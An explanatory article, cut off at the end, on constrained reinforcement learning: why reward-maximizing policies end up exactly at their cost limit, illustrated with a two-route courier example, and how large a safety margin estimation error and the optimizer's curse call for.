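# Why reward-maximizing agents move to the edge of their constraints, and whether to build in slack

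## Reward, limits and slack

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward while keeping a second number, the cost, within a limit. The cost measures harm or risk, such as collisions, falls, overdoses or harmful answers. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, name robotics, autonomous driving and healthcare as promising fields for the method and list language-model training among its newer uses. An agent that does well under such a limit tends to end up right at it, because in many tasks taking a little more risk earns a little more reward. This leaves no margin for error if the designer has measured the cost slightly wrong or if the trained agent slightly misses the limit.

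### Reward and cost

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. The policy can be random, so that in the same situation the agent takes, for example, one action 70% of the time and does something else the other 30%. Training gradually changes the policy so that actions that led to reward become more frequent.

When an agent is trained on reward alone, harm can count only as a deduction from that reward, and the designer has to choose its size. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated robot tasks, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine at the start and trips pay well, the car may profit from reckless driving. In the constrained version, the designer instead fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts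 the fine until the car meets that rate. This adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the release, that designers generally have no calculation they can check before training that converts a desired level of safety into the correct fine. A fine that is too small produces an unsafe agent, while one that is too severe may produce an agent that learns nothing. A fixed fine also does not account for harm during training, even if the finished agent behaves well.

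Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constraints may only move the problem elsewhere. Someone still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there yields an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. They also conjecture that a prohibition on striking people carries over from task to task, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. They may well be right, but a limit on cost protects only against the harms that the cost function includes.

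### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost to each step and a limit on the total. Since both the world and the policy may be random, totals vary from one run to the next. The model therefore works with expected values, where an expected value is the average over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability. Write R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the limit. The problem is then to

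maximize R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

In tasks without a natural end, later steps count for less in the totals. With a discount factor γ just below 1, the expected cost of a policy π is C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], where E is the expected value and c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs at successive steps. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it keeps every cost within its limit.

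Whoever designs the system chooses the limit, d. In the simulator that Ray and colleagues built, a robot incurs a cost of 1 at any step where it does something unsafe, such as entering a danger zone or knocking a vase.

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave the model its unified treatment. It considers a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, who optimizes one of them while keeping the others within limits. In a typical case, a queue with one server, the state is the number of customers in the queue and delay is a cost. For small models with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly.

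Robots have far too many states for that. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. It introduced the first general-purpose algorithm for the constrained problem that guarantees the policy will nearly satisfy the constraint at every update. The proven worst case is d plus an error term that grows with the size of the update. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safety during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes CMDPs as the prevalent formalism in the field.

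### A courier with two routes

A courier makes one delivery a day and has two routes to choose from.

| Route | Reward per trip | Cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 40 |
| Slow | 6 | 10 |

The cost measures risk in arbitrary points. The employer allows an average cost of at most 25 per trip, so d = 25. The courier may choose between the routes at random, say by rolling a die each morning, so a policy here is just the probability of taking the fast route.

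Taking the fast route every day earns 10 but has a cost of 40, which is over the limit of 25, so it is not feasible. Taking the slow route every day is feasible, earns 6, and leaves 15 points of the limit unused. A courier who takes the fast route one day in ten has an expected reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 and an expected cost of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. The unused 12 points are slack. A policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 has no slack, and the limit is then an active constraint.

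Slack can have any cause, such as caution, ignorance of the fast route, or a training run that ended early. Slack that a designer builds in on purpose is called a margin. If the employer tells the courier to average no more than 20 while the real limit stays at 25, the margin is 5.

Constrained problems often require random mixing because, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, any fixed choice may break a limit that a mix of choices would meet exactly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that if a problem with M limits has any feasible policy, some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. The courier has one limit and so needs at most one extra route.

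In the control-engineering literature, "slack" means nearly the opposite of what it means here. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the amount by which a softened constraint lets a system exceed the limit, so more slack means more violation.

### Three kinds of edge

The courier's limit applies to an average. "Edge" can also mean the boundary of a physically safe region, or the score at which a classifier starts blocking items. The mathematics and the meaning of slack differ in each case.

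A limit of 25 on average cost allows the courier to take the fast route, which has a cost of 40 each time, as long as enough slow days balance it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a policy can keep to its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), individual runs can go wrong even under the optimal policy, because the limit pools all starting points and all runs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety in expectation is not enough where one collision is a catastrophe.

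Wachi and colleagues set out seven formulations of the limit, ranging from one on expected total cost to a stricter one that must hold at every step with probability 1. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) explains that when the limit applies step by step, low cost at one step cannot offset excess cost at another. If the employer applied the 25-point limit to every trip, the courier would have to take the slow route every day, leaving 15 points of slack that could not be used up by mixing in fast trips. But a courier who could ride at any speed between the two, and who earned more for riding faster, would still go up to 25 points on each trip. The pull toward the edge therefore depends partly on the form of the limit and on the choices available.

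A designer may also limit the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that this probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. If the designer holds that number to 0.01 per run, at most one run in a hundred enters an unsafe state. The true share is often smaller because unsafe steps come in clusters. If a robot that strays into a danger zone always spends ten steps there, an average of 0.01 unsafe steps means only one bad run in a thousand. For a designer who would tolerate one in a hundred, this limit is ten times stricter than necessary and creates unintended slack.

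The physical edge is a boundary between states of the world. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use the example of a cart that balances an upright pole. The cart must stay on its track and the pole must stay within a certain angle of vertical. Checking both conditions at each moment is not enough, because the pole may still be within its angle while falling too fast for any push on the cart to save it. Schoellig and colleagues state the general rule that some states satisfy every constraint but lead to a violation that no later action can prevent. A region counts as safe only if the system can start anywhere in it and stay in it indefinitely. The edge of the safe region therefore often lies inside the limits set by the constraints. For a car approaching a wall, that edge is the last point at which braking can still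 prevent a crash.

Control engineers often guard this boundary with a barrier function, a number b that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple version, b may shrink by no more than a fixed fraction at each step. If b is the distance to the edge and the fraction is one tenth, a robot ten meters away may move at most one meter closer in the next step, and a robot one meter away at most ten centimeters. The robot can keep approaching the edge but never cross it, provided that the model of its motion is right. The condition applies to every run rather than to an average over runs, so Kushwaha and Biron consider the CMDP's limit on expected cost a weaker requirement.

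The third kind of edge is the threshold in a classifier, a program that sorts items into allowed and forbidden by comparing each item's score with that threshold. Nothing physical changes at the threshold, and an item just on the permitted side may be harmless or may be a mistake. Moving the threshold one way blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones, and moving it the other way lets more of both through. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses "margin" for the distance between an item's score and the threshold, on either side. This margin measures how clear-cut a single case is, not how much room a designer reserves under a limit. Language models that refuse requests raise the same issue of where to draw the line. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 models and found rates of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless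 requests that resemble harmful ones, from 0.26% to 40.70%.

One delivery service could have all three edges at once. The courier's average risk may be exactly at the limit of 25 while the bicycle never comes near the curb, and the dispatcher's software may block a safe street because the street's score is slightly above the threshold.

### Room below the limit

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if every policy that would be best without the limit breaks it, the best permitted policy uses the whole limit. This applies to the courier, because taking the fast route every day would earn the most but costs 40, which is over the limit. Fan and colleagues therefore regard slack as unused budget that an agent can often convert into reward, and they criticize standard training methods for often settling short of the limit.

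Ray and colleagues argue that, for most safety requirements, lowering the cost beyond a certain point no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit marks that point. On this view, a courier whose cost averages 13 when the limit is 25 has given up reward without becoming usefully safer.

The argument assumes that d is set correctly and that the agent's true cost is what the designer believes it to be. The employer has to estimate the expected cost from a record of trips. With daily costs of 10 and 40, the average over thirty trips can easily miss the true figure by two or three points, so a courier whose policy averages 27 may show 24 for the month and pass. A margin of 5 would have covered an error of that size, but it would also have reduced the courier's reward somewhat in every month when the estimate was right. If an optimal agent leaves no slack, the designer has to decide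 whether to add some, and how much.

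## Why the best permitted policy uses up its limit

A courier who takes the slow route every day can earn more by taking the fast route on some days, until the average cost reaches the limit of 25. The same holds in any finite constrained Markov decision process in which the limit rules out the highest reward. The proof averages two policies, which takes some care when an agent makes more than one decision.

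### Occupancy measures

Suppose a courier comes to two forks in the road during a delivery and takes the riskier turn with probability p at the first and q at the second. The chance of taking both risky turns is p × q, so a policy halfway between two others doesn't necessarily have a reward or a cost halfway between theirs.

The way around this is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. This description is the policy's occupancy measure. For a state s and an action a it is

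ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(state s and action a at step t).

The discount factor γ gives later visits less weight, just as it does later costs, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that expected reward is then a weighted sum,

R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Expected cost has the same form, with costs in place of rewards. Both are linear in ρ.

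Only some tables of numbers are occupancy measures, because an agent cannot be in a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. For each state, the total visits must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted arrivals from earlier steps. These flow equations are linear too. Together with the requirement that no entry is negative, they mark out a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. The CMDP then becomes a linear program:

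maximize Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a), subject to the flow equations, ρ ≥ 0 and Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d.

Every point of the polytope corresponds to a stationary policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows how to recover that policy. The probability of taking an action in a given state is the number of visits to the state in which that action is taken, divided by all visits to the state. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this the "hidden convexity" of the problem.

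Averaging two occupancy measures amounts to tossing a coin once, at the start, and following one policy or the other from then on. Suppose that under policy A the courier spends 40% of all steps at a bridge and always crosses, while under policy B the courier spends 10% there and always turns back. In the average, the courier crosses on 20% of all steps and turns back on 5%, so the stationary policy that matches it crosses with probability 20/25, or 80%. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities at the bridge would instead give 50%.

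### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues state the result for a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, over all stationary policies. If at least one policy is feasible, and every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit d, then every best feasible policy has a cost of exactly d.

The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose some best feasible policy π* has slack, so that C(π*) < d. Take any policy π₀ that maximizes reward when there is no limit. By assumption, C(π₀) > d.
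2. The reward of π₀ is strictly higher than that of π*. If the two were equal, π* would itself be an unconstrained maximizer that respects the limit, and the assumption excludes such a policy.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures, with weight 1 − t on π* and weight t on π₀. The polytope is convex, so some stationary policy has the mixed measure.
4. Since reward is linear in the measure, the mixture's reward is (1 − t)R(π*) + tR(π₀), which exceeds R(π*) for every t above zero.
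5. The mixture's cost is (1 − t)C(π*) + tC(π₀). It stays within the limit as long as t is at most (d − C(π*)) / (C(π₀) − C(π*)), which is a positive number.
6. A small enough t therefore gives a feasible policy with more reward than π*, although π* was supposed to be the best.

A courier who takes the fast route one day in ten has a cost of 13, so the bound in step 5 is (25 − 13)/(40 − 13), or 4/9. Putting a weight of 4/9 on the fast-every-day policy raises the share of days on the fast route from 10% to 50%.

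The assumption has to cover every unconstrained maximizer because several policies can tie for the highest reward. Suppose a third route also pays 10 but has a cost of 20. A courier who always takes it earns as much as anyone can, with 5 points of slack. Taking the fast route on some days would use up the slack without earning more, so all costs from 20 to 25 are equally good for reward.

### The courier's solution and the shadow price

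Let p be the probability of taking the faster of two routes. The expected reward is 6 + 4p and the expected cost is 10 + 30p. The limit of 25 allows p up to 0.5, and reward rises with p, so the best policy takes each route half the time. Its expected reward is 8 and its expected cost is exactly 25.

If the employer raises the limit to 26, p can rise by 1/30 and reward by 4/30, or about 0.133. This increase in reward is the shadow price of the limit, and it is the same for any limit between 10 and 40. No policy can meet a limit below 10. Once the limit reaches 40, the courier can take the fast route every day, so raising it further adds no reward.

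The Lagrangian puts reward and cost into one formula by charging a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, for each point of cost above the limit and crediting the same amount for each point below it:

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(10 + 30p − 25).

| Multiplier λ | Best choice of p | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 (always fast) | 8.5 |
| 4/30 | any p | 8 |
| 0.20 | 0 (always slow) | 9 |

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of L is at least the best permitted reward, because a feasible policy never incurs the charge and may receive the credit. The lowest of these upper bounds is 8, at λ = 4/30, which equals the courier's best permitted reward. In linear programs, the lowest upper bound always equals the best permitted reward if a best feasible policy exists, a property called strong duality.

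Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, derive complementary slackness from this agreement. At the optimal multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of the best policy is its reward plus λ*(d − C(π*)). That total cannot exceed the lowest upper bound, which equals the reward alone. The added term must therefore be zero:

λ* × (d − C(π*)) = 0.

Either the multiplier or the slack is zero. At a limit of 25, the multiplier is 0.133 and the courier has no slack. If the limit were 50, the courier would take the fast route every day and have 10 points of slack, and the multiplier would be zero.

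Boyd and Vandenberghe also show that the shadow price λ* bounds the effect of changing a limit. Loosening the limit by one unit raises the reward by at most λ*, and tightening it by one unit lowers the reward by at least λ*. For large changes, the actual effect may differ from an estimate based on the shadow price. For example, raising the courier's limit from 25 to 60 would increase its reward by only 2, while multiplying the change by the shadow price gives about 4.7 (35 × 0.133).

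A policy with slack bounds the multiplier from above. The slow route earns 6 with 15 points of slack, so its Lagrangian at λ* is 6 + 15λ*. This cannot exceed 8, so λ* is at most 2/15, which is its exact value here. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses strong duality to bound the multiplier in a more general setting. In practice, if some cautious policy earns nearly as much as the best one, the last points of the limit cannot add much reward.

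Knowing λ* is not enough to find the best policy, because at λ* = 4/30 every mix of routes gives the same Lagrangian, even taking the fast route every day, which exceeds the limit by 15. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time, any strategy breaks even on average, but only the evenly random one leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, only the half-and-half policy gives no reason to change λ, since λ should rise if the policy is always fast and fall if it is always slow.

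### Where slack remains

The simplest exception is a limit that does not bind. If the policy with the highest reward, ignoring the limit, has a cost below d, it is also the best permitted policy, and using the remaining room would not increase reward. A designer therefore cannot tell from a trained agent's slack alone whether training fell short or the task offers no extra reward for more risk.

Banning randomness also leaves slack, because the courier then has to take the slow route every day, 15 points below the limit. Raising the limit from 25 to 39 would change nothing, but raising it to 40 would lift the reward to 10. The courier could reach an average of 25 without randomness by alternating routes each day, but only if the rule may depend on the date.

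There are good reasons to accept the loss from banning randomized policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, argues that deterministic policies are predictable and easier to trust, contrasting them with a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that an operator who decides at random has trouble accounting for any single decision. But the same post shows that in some problems the ban can lose the entire gap between the best policy and the worst. The ban also makes computation harder, because finding the best deterministic policy under a limit on expected cost is NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case exactly unless P = NP, but McMahan's algorithm finds nearly optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time.

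*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that there is an optimal policy that randomizes only up to a certain step and is deterministic from then on. Such a policy has to depend on the time, as the courier's timetable does.

With several limits, the theorem guarantees only that at least one is active. If all had slack, a small enough step toward an unconstrained maximizer would earn more without breaking any limit. Suppose the employer also limits average wear on the bicycle to 6 points per trip. A fast trip causes 8 points of wear and a slow trip 2, so the half-and-half policy averages 5, and the wear limit has slack of 1 and a multiplier of zero. If the employer lowers the wear limit to 4, the courier can take the fast route only one day in three. Average risk then falls to 20, leaving 5 points of slack under the risk limit, and the risk multiplier drops to zero. Nobody planned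 this slack as a margin against risk, and it would disappear if the employer bought a sturdier bicycle.

Restricting the set of policies can leave slack, just as banning randomization can. If the courier's scheduling software offered only fast shares of 0%, 30% and 100%, the best feasible choice would be 30%, with a cost of 19 and slack of 6. A neural network also restricts the set, since its parameters cannot always reproduce every policy. Fan and colleagues prove that if the network can attain the best permitted reward exactly, every best setting of its parameters still uses the whole limit.

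Even then, training may not find such a setting. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that, for language models, the training objective is concave when the designer optimizes over all random policies, but not when the designer optimizes over a network's parameters. Concave means that the objective never falls below a straight line drawn between two of its points, so any local peak is also the highest. Without concavity, training can stop at a lower peak inside the limit, where every small change reduces the objective. The theorem describes the best policy, and a trained policy may fall short of it.

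### Reward minus a KL penalty

Designers who train language models often subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. This penalty makes the objective nonlinear in the occupancy measure, but the mixing proof still works because the objective is concave.

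We can see why by writing the penalty as the sum of ρ(s, a) × log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), where π_ref is the reference policy. The part with π_ref is linear in ρ, because π_ref is fixed. The other part is the negative entropy of the policy, a measure of how concentrated its choices are. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when two occupancy measures are mixed, the average of their separate negative entropies minus that of the mixture is a weighted sum of KL divergences, which is never negative. So the penalty of a mixture is at most the average of the two penalties. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves the same for any penalty that is convex in the action probabilities.

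In step 4 of the proof, the equation becomes an inequality. The mixture scores at least (1 − t) times the score of π* plus t times the score of π₀, which is still more than the score of π*. The cost calculation does not change, but the assumption must now hold for every policy that maximizes reward minus penalty.

Suppose the courier's habit is to take the fast route one day in ten, and the employer subtracts from the reward β times the KL divergence of the courier's policy from this habit. With β = 1 and no limit, the best fast share is about 86%, for a cost of about 36. The limit of 25 therefore binds, and the best permitted share is again 50%. With β = 4, the best share without a limit is about 23%, for a cost of 17, so the limit no longer binds and the courier has 8 points of slack.

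The penalty also removes the tie between routes. With β = 1, the shadow price falls to about 0.06, and at that price an even split is the only maximizer. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this property to turn constrained training into ordinary training with a fixed price on cost. That price has to be optimal, because an arbitrary one does not in general lead to the constrained optimum.

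### The edge of a cliff

The theorem concerns a budget of expected cost, and using up that budget is different from being close to a physical danger. Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows the difference. An agent crosses a grid from start to goal, and the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. During learning, the agent moves randomly 10% of the time to explore.

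Two common learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA, lead to different paths. Both estimate the future reward for each action in each square, and after every move they correct the estimate using the reward received and the estimated value of the next action. For that next action, Q-learning uses the best one available in the new square, while SARSA uses the one the agent actually takes, which is sometimes random. Q-learning therefore learns the values of the shortest path as if the agent would make no more random moves, and the agent occasionally falls while exploring. SARSA takes the random moves into account and learns a longer path farther from the edge, and its agent collects more reward during training.

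A rough calculation explains the detour. One random move in four goes toward the cliff, so the chance of falling from a square on the edge is 2.5% per step. Each fall loses 100 points, so the agent loses an average of 2.5 points on each such square, and the path has ten of them. Walking one row farther from the edge adds only two steps, which lose 2 points. If random moves made up less than about 1% of all moves, the path along the edge would be better again. When the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero, both methods converge on that path.

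SARSA stays away from the cliff because that is the best response to the agent's own errors. The distance is therefore not a safety margin, and it lasts only as long as those errors are part of the training. A designer could replace the penalty for falling with a limit of, say, one fall per hundred trips. An agent that never slipped could then walk along the edge without using any of the limit, while one that slipped often might have to stay a row away and still use all of it.

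### Slack as lost reward

Fan and colleagues also calculate what an agent gives up by stopping short of the limit. Their result concerns a small change to the parameters of a policy that has slack. Let g_r be the gradient of reward, the direction in parameter space in which reward rises fastest, and g_c the gradient of cost. If the two point partly the same way, a step along g_c that uses a fraction β of the slack (here β is just a number between 0 and 1) raises reward by approximately

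β × slack × ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²,

where ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ measures how far the two gradients agree and ‖g_c‖ is the length of g_c. The policy remains strictly within the limit. The courier's only parameter is p, with gradients of 4 for reward and 30 for cost, so the last factor is 4 × 30/900, or 0.133. This is the shadow price again. A courier at p = 0.1 has 12 points of slack, and using half of it raises reward by 6 × 0.133 = 0.8, from 6.4 to 7.2.

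The formula is exact for the courier because reward and cost are linear in p. In a neural network, it holds only when the slack is small enough that curvature doesn't matter. Fan and colleagues also note that some policies inside the limit lose no reward by staying there, because taking more risk would lower the reward when the gradients point in opposing directions. Their training method still steers policies toward the limit, whether they are above or below it.

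Others in the field judge methods similarly. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares methods over a range of cost budgets and faults one of them, SCARED, because it "does not fully convert available budget into return". Another method, Safe Meta, earned more reward than the paper's own method but often exceeded the budget, with an average cost of around 6 under a budget of 1.

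The case against slack is strong if the designer has chosen d well. A designer who wants an average cost of 20 can set the limit to 20, and everyone can then see and debate that number. An agent that stops at 20 under a limit of 25 in effect follows a second limit that nobody chose, and the courier loses 0.67 points of reward per trip as a result. Slack on an average also gives poor protection against single bad outcomes. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* addresses that risk directly by capping the cost of each action at a threshold that depends on the remaining budget and the time left.

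The case for using up the limit weakens if the employer has measured the cost wrongly. Suppose the fast route costs 50, but the employer believes it costs 40. The half-and-half policy then has a true cost of 30, which breaks the limit of 25, although the employer records exactly 25. Within the true limit, a courier can earn at most 7.5, by taking the fast route three days in eight. The remaining half point of the apparent optimum of 8 came from breaking the limit, so a courier who stopped short of the limit would have lost less than the calculation suggests.

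The measurement can also be right at first and become wrong later. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent starts in either a left or a right state, and a second reward must average at least zero. Starting on the right adds 1 to this second reward. On the left, the agent can stay, which adds nothing, or move right, which subtracts 1 but earns more of the main reward. If 60% of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right two times in three, and the second reward averages exactly zero. If the share of left starts later rises to 70%, the same policy averages about −0.17 and breaks the same limit. An agent that moved right only two times in five would have stayed within the limit in both cases.

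## How large a margin the mathematics calls for

Suppose the employer's estimate of the courier's expected cost is as likely to be too high as too low. A courier who maximizes reward takes the fast route often enough to bring the estimated cost to exactly 25, the limit. The true cost is then over 25 whenever the estimate is too low, which is half the time.

### The optimizer's curse

Violations become more frequent when the employer compares many candidates. Suppose ten route plans all have a true cost of 27, and the employer estimates each cost separately, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. Any single plan appears to meet the limit of 25 about 34% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten appears to meet it is 98.5%. An employer who looks for the best-paid plan that seems to comply will almost always find one, even though all ten exceed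 the limit.

The cost estimate for the plan that looks cheapest is too low on average, even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the average of the lowest of several estimates is never higher than the lowest of their averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates this effect to overfitting in machine learning and credits its name, the optimizer's curse, to Smith and Winkler (2006).

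More data makes the errors smaller but not necessarily rarer. According to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the chance of being too optimistic about the chosen solution does not vanish as the sample grows. An employer with four times as many trips on record will miss the limit about as often, but by about half as much.

To make violations rare, the designer has to aim below the limit. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) proves a version of this. The designer must deliberately overestimate the cost if the probability that the true cost exceeds the estimate is to fall exponentially with the amount of data. Overestimating the cost has the same effect as a margin.

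In stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with random quantities, a standard method replaces the unknown distribution of those quantities with random samples and requires the constraint to hold on most of them. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) traces the idea to Sen (1992) and the rigorous results to Luedtke and Ahmed (2008). *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) describes two ways to build a margin into Luedtke and Ahmed's method. If a true violation rate of 5% is acceptable, the designer can allow violations on only 3% of the samples. The designer can also require the other samples to satisfy the constraint with some room to spare.

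The risk also depends on how many constraints are active. Suppose a solution satisfies the constraints in all of 100 random samples, and the designer wants it to break a constraint in at most 5% of new cases. Under the regularity conditions in *On Feasibility of Sample Average Approximation Solutions* (2019), the chance of missing that target is at most 0.6% with one active constraint and at most about 12% with three.

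### Margins tested on the wrong cases

A designer might set a margin by checking the estimate of the constrained quantity on random cases and choosing a margin large enough to cover 90% of the errors, a method called conformal prediction. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such margins in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* on three engineering problems: a chemical reactor that must produce enough benzene, a plant with a minimum product flow, and a water network that needs a minimum pressure at every junction. In each, an optimizer chose designs using a learned approximation of the constraint, and a simulator then checked whether the designs met the real one.

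| Problem | Violations without a margin | Violations with a 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin covered 89% to 94% of random designs but made almost no difference. One likely reason is that the learned models already overestimated the constraint at most of their training points, so a small extra margin was enough to cover 90% of random errors.

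In a second experiment, on the reactor and the plant, a 90% margin covered as few as 17% of the designs the optimizer chose. In almost every run, coverage was 12 to 70 percentage points lower for the chosen designs than for random designs equally close to the boundary. Closeness to the boundary therefore cannot explain the whole loss. The optimizer also tends to land on parts of the boundary where the model is too lenient. Adding a penalty that pulled the optimizer back from the boundary raised coverage to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

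Thind and colleagues also prove that a margin's coverage of random cases, by itself, gives no information about its coverage of the cases an optimizer chooses. In their example, a design is a point in a square, with coordinates u and v between 0 and 1. The true constraint is u + v ≤ 1, but the model requires only v ≤ 1. Its error equals u, so a margin of 0.9, which tightens the model's constraint to v ≤ 0.1, covers 90% of random points. An optimizer that maximizes v then picks v = 0.1. If its objective also rewards a small u, it picks u = 0 and meets the true constraint, but if its objective rewards a large u, it picks u = 1 and breaks it. The violation rate is therefore the share of problems that reward a large u, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Raising the coverage to 99% makes the violations smaller but no less frequent.

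Their remedy is to test a margin on the optimizer's own choices. The designer fixes the margin, has the optimizer solve 300 new problems and checks every answer in the simulator. For a target violation rate of 12%, the margin passes if at most 19 answers break the constraint. This limit is 6.3% of the answers, set below the target to allow for luck. In trials on further problems, answers broke the constraint at most 5% of the time with the 22 margins that had passed, and 13% to 20% of the time with the 8 that had failed.

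The test needs 1,800 simulator runs to choose and certify one margin, and its result also holds only for the same optimizer and mix of problems. An employer could apply the idea by checking the schedule the courier proposes against a new record of trips.

A margin can also vary from case to case. At the highest cost level the researchers compared, adding the same margin everywhere left 26% of reactor designs in violation, while a correction learned from errors on the designs the optimizer chose left 7%. The advantage was smaller for the water network, where the learned model was already very accurate. The constant margin left 22% in violation and the correction 10%, and some simpler methods did slightly better than the correction.

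### Zero-violation theorems

In constrained reinforcement learning, researchers have proved that a small margin can remove violations without slowing learning very much. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest account. Over T rounds of training, its basic method falls short of the best reward and exceeds the limit by average amounts that shrink in proportion to T^(−1/3). If the limit used in training is tightened by an amount of the same order, the policies may exceed the tightened limit on average, but they stay within the original one. The reward shortfall is larger but still shrinks at the same rate. If the objective is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, both rates improve to T^(−1/2).

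The proof requires a strictly feasible policy, one with slack under the original limit. Call its slack ζ and the tightening κ. A mixture that puts weight κ/ζ on this policy and the rest on the best permitted policy has at least κ of slack. Its reward is lower than the best permitted policy's by κ/ζ times the gap between the two policies' rewards, so the best policy under the tightened limit loses at most that much. For the courier, the slow route has 15 points of slack and earns 2 points less than the best permitted policy. A margin of 5 puts a weight of 1/3 on the slow route and loses 0.67, the same figure the shadow price gives. A margin above 15 is impossible, because no policy has that much slack.

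*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound on the lost reward and lets κ shrink as 1/√T, where T is the number of samples. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best reward, while the best earlier method with zero violation needed 1/ε⁵. Halving the reward error therefore takes about 4 times as many samples instead of 32.

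The "zero" here is an expected value, averaged over all possible training runs, so the policy from a single run may still break the limit. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy*, extend the approach to large problems in which a neural network may represent the policy. They guarantee zero violation on average over all the policies that training passes through, so cautious policies at one stage can offset violations at another. The reward also falls further short if the network cannot represent every policy.

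A stronger guarantee covers the policy that the designer actually receives. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, prove that their method returns a policy that respects the limit with high probability. They compare two goals for a problem with S states, A actions and discount factor γ, where ζ is now the largest slack that any policy has. If the policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, the number of samples required is on the order of

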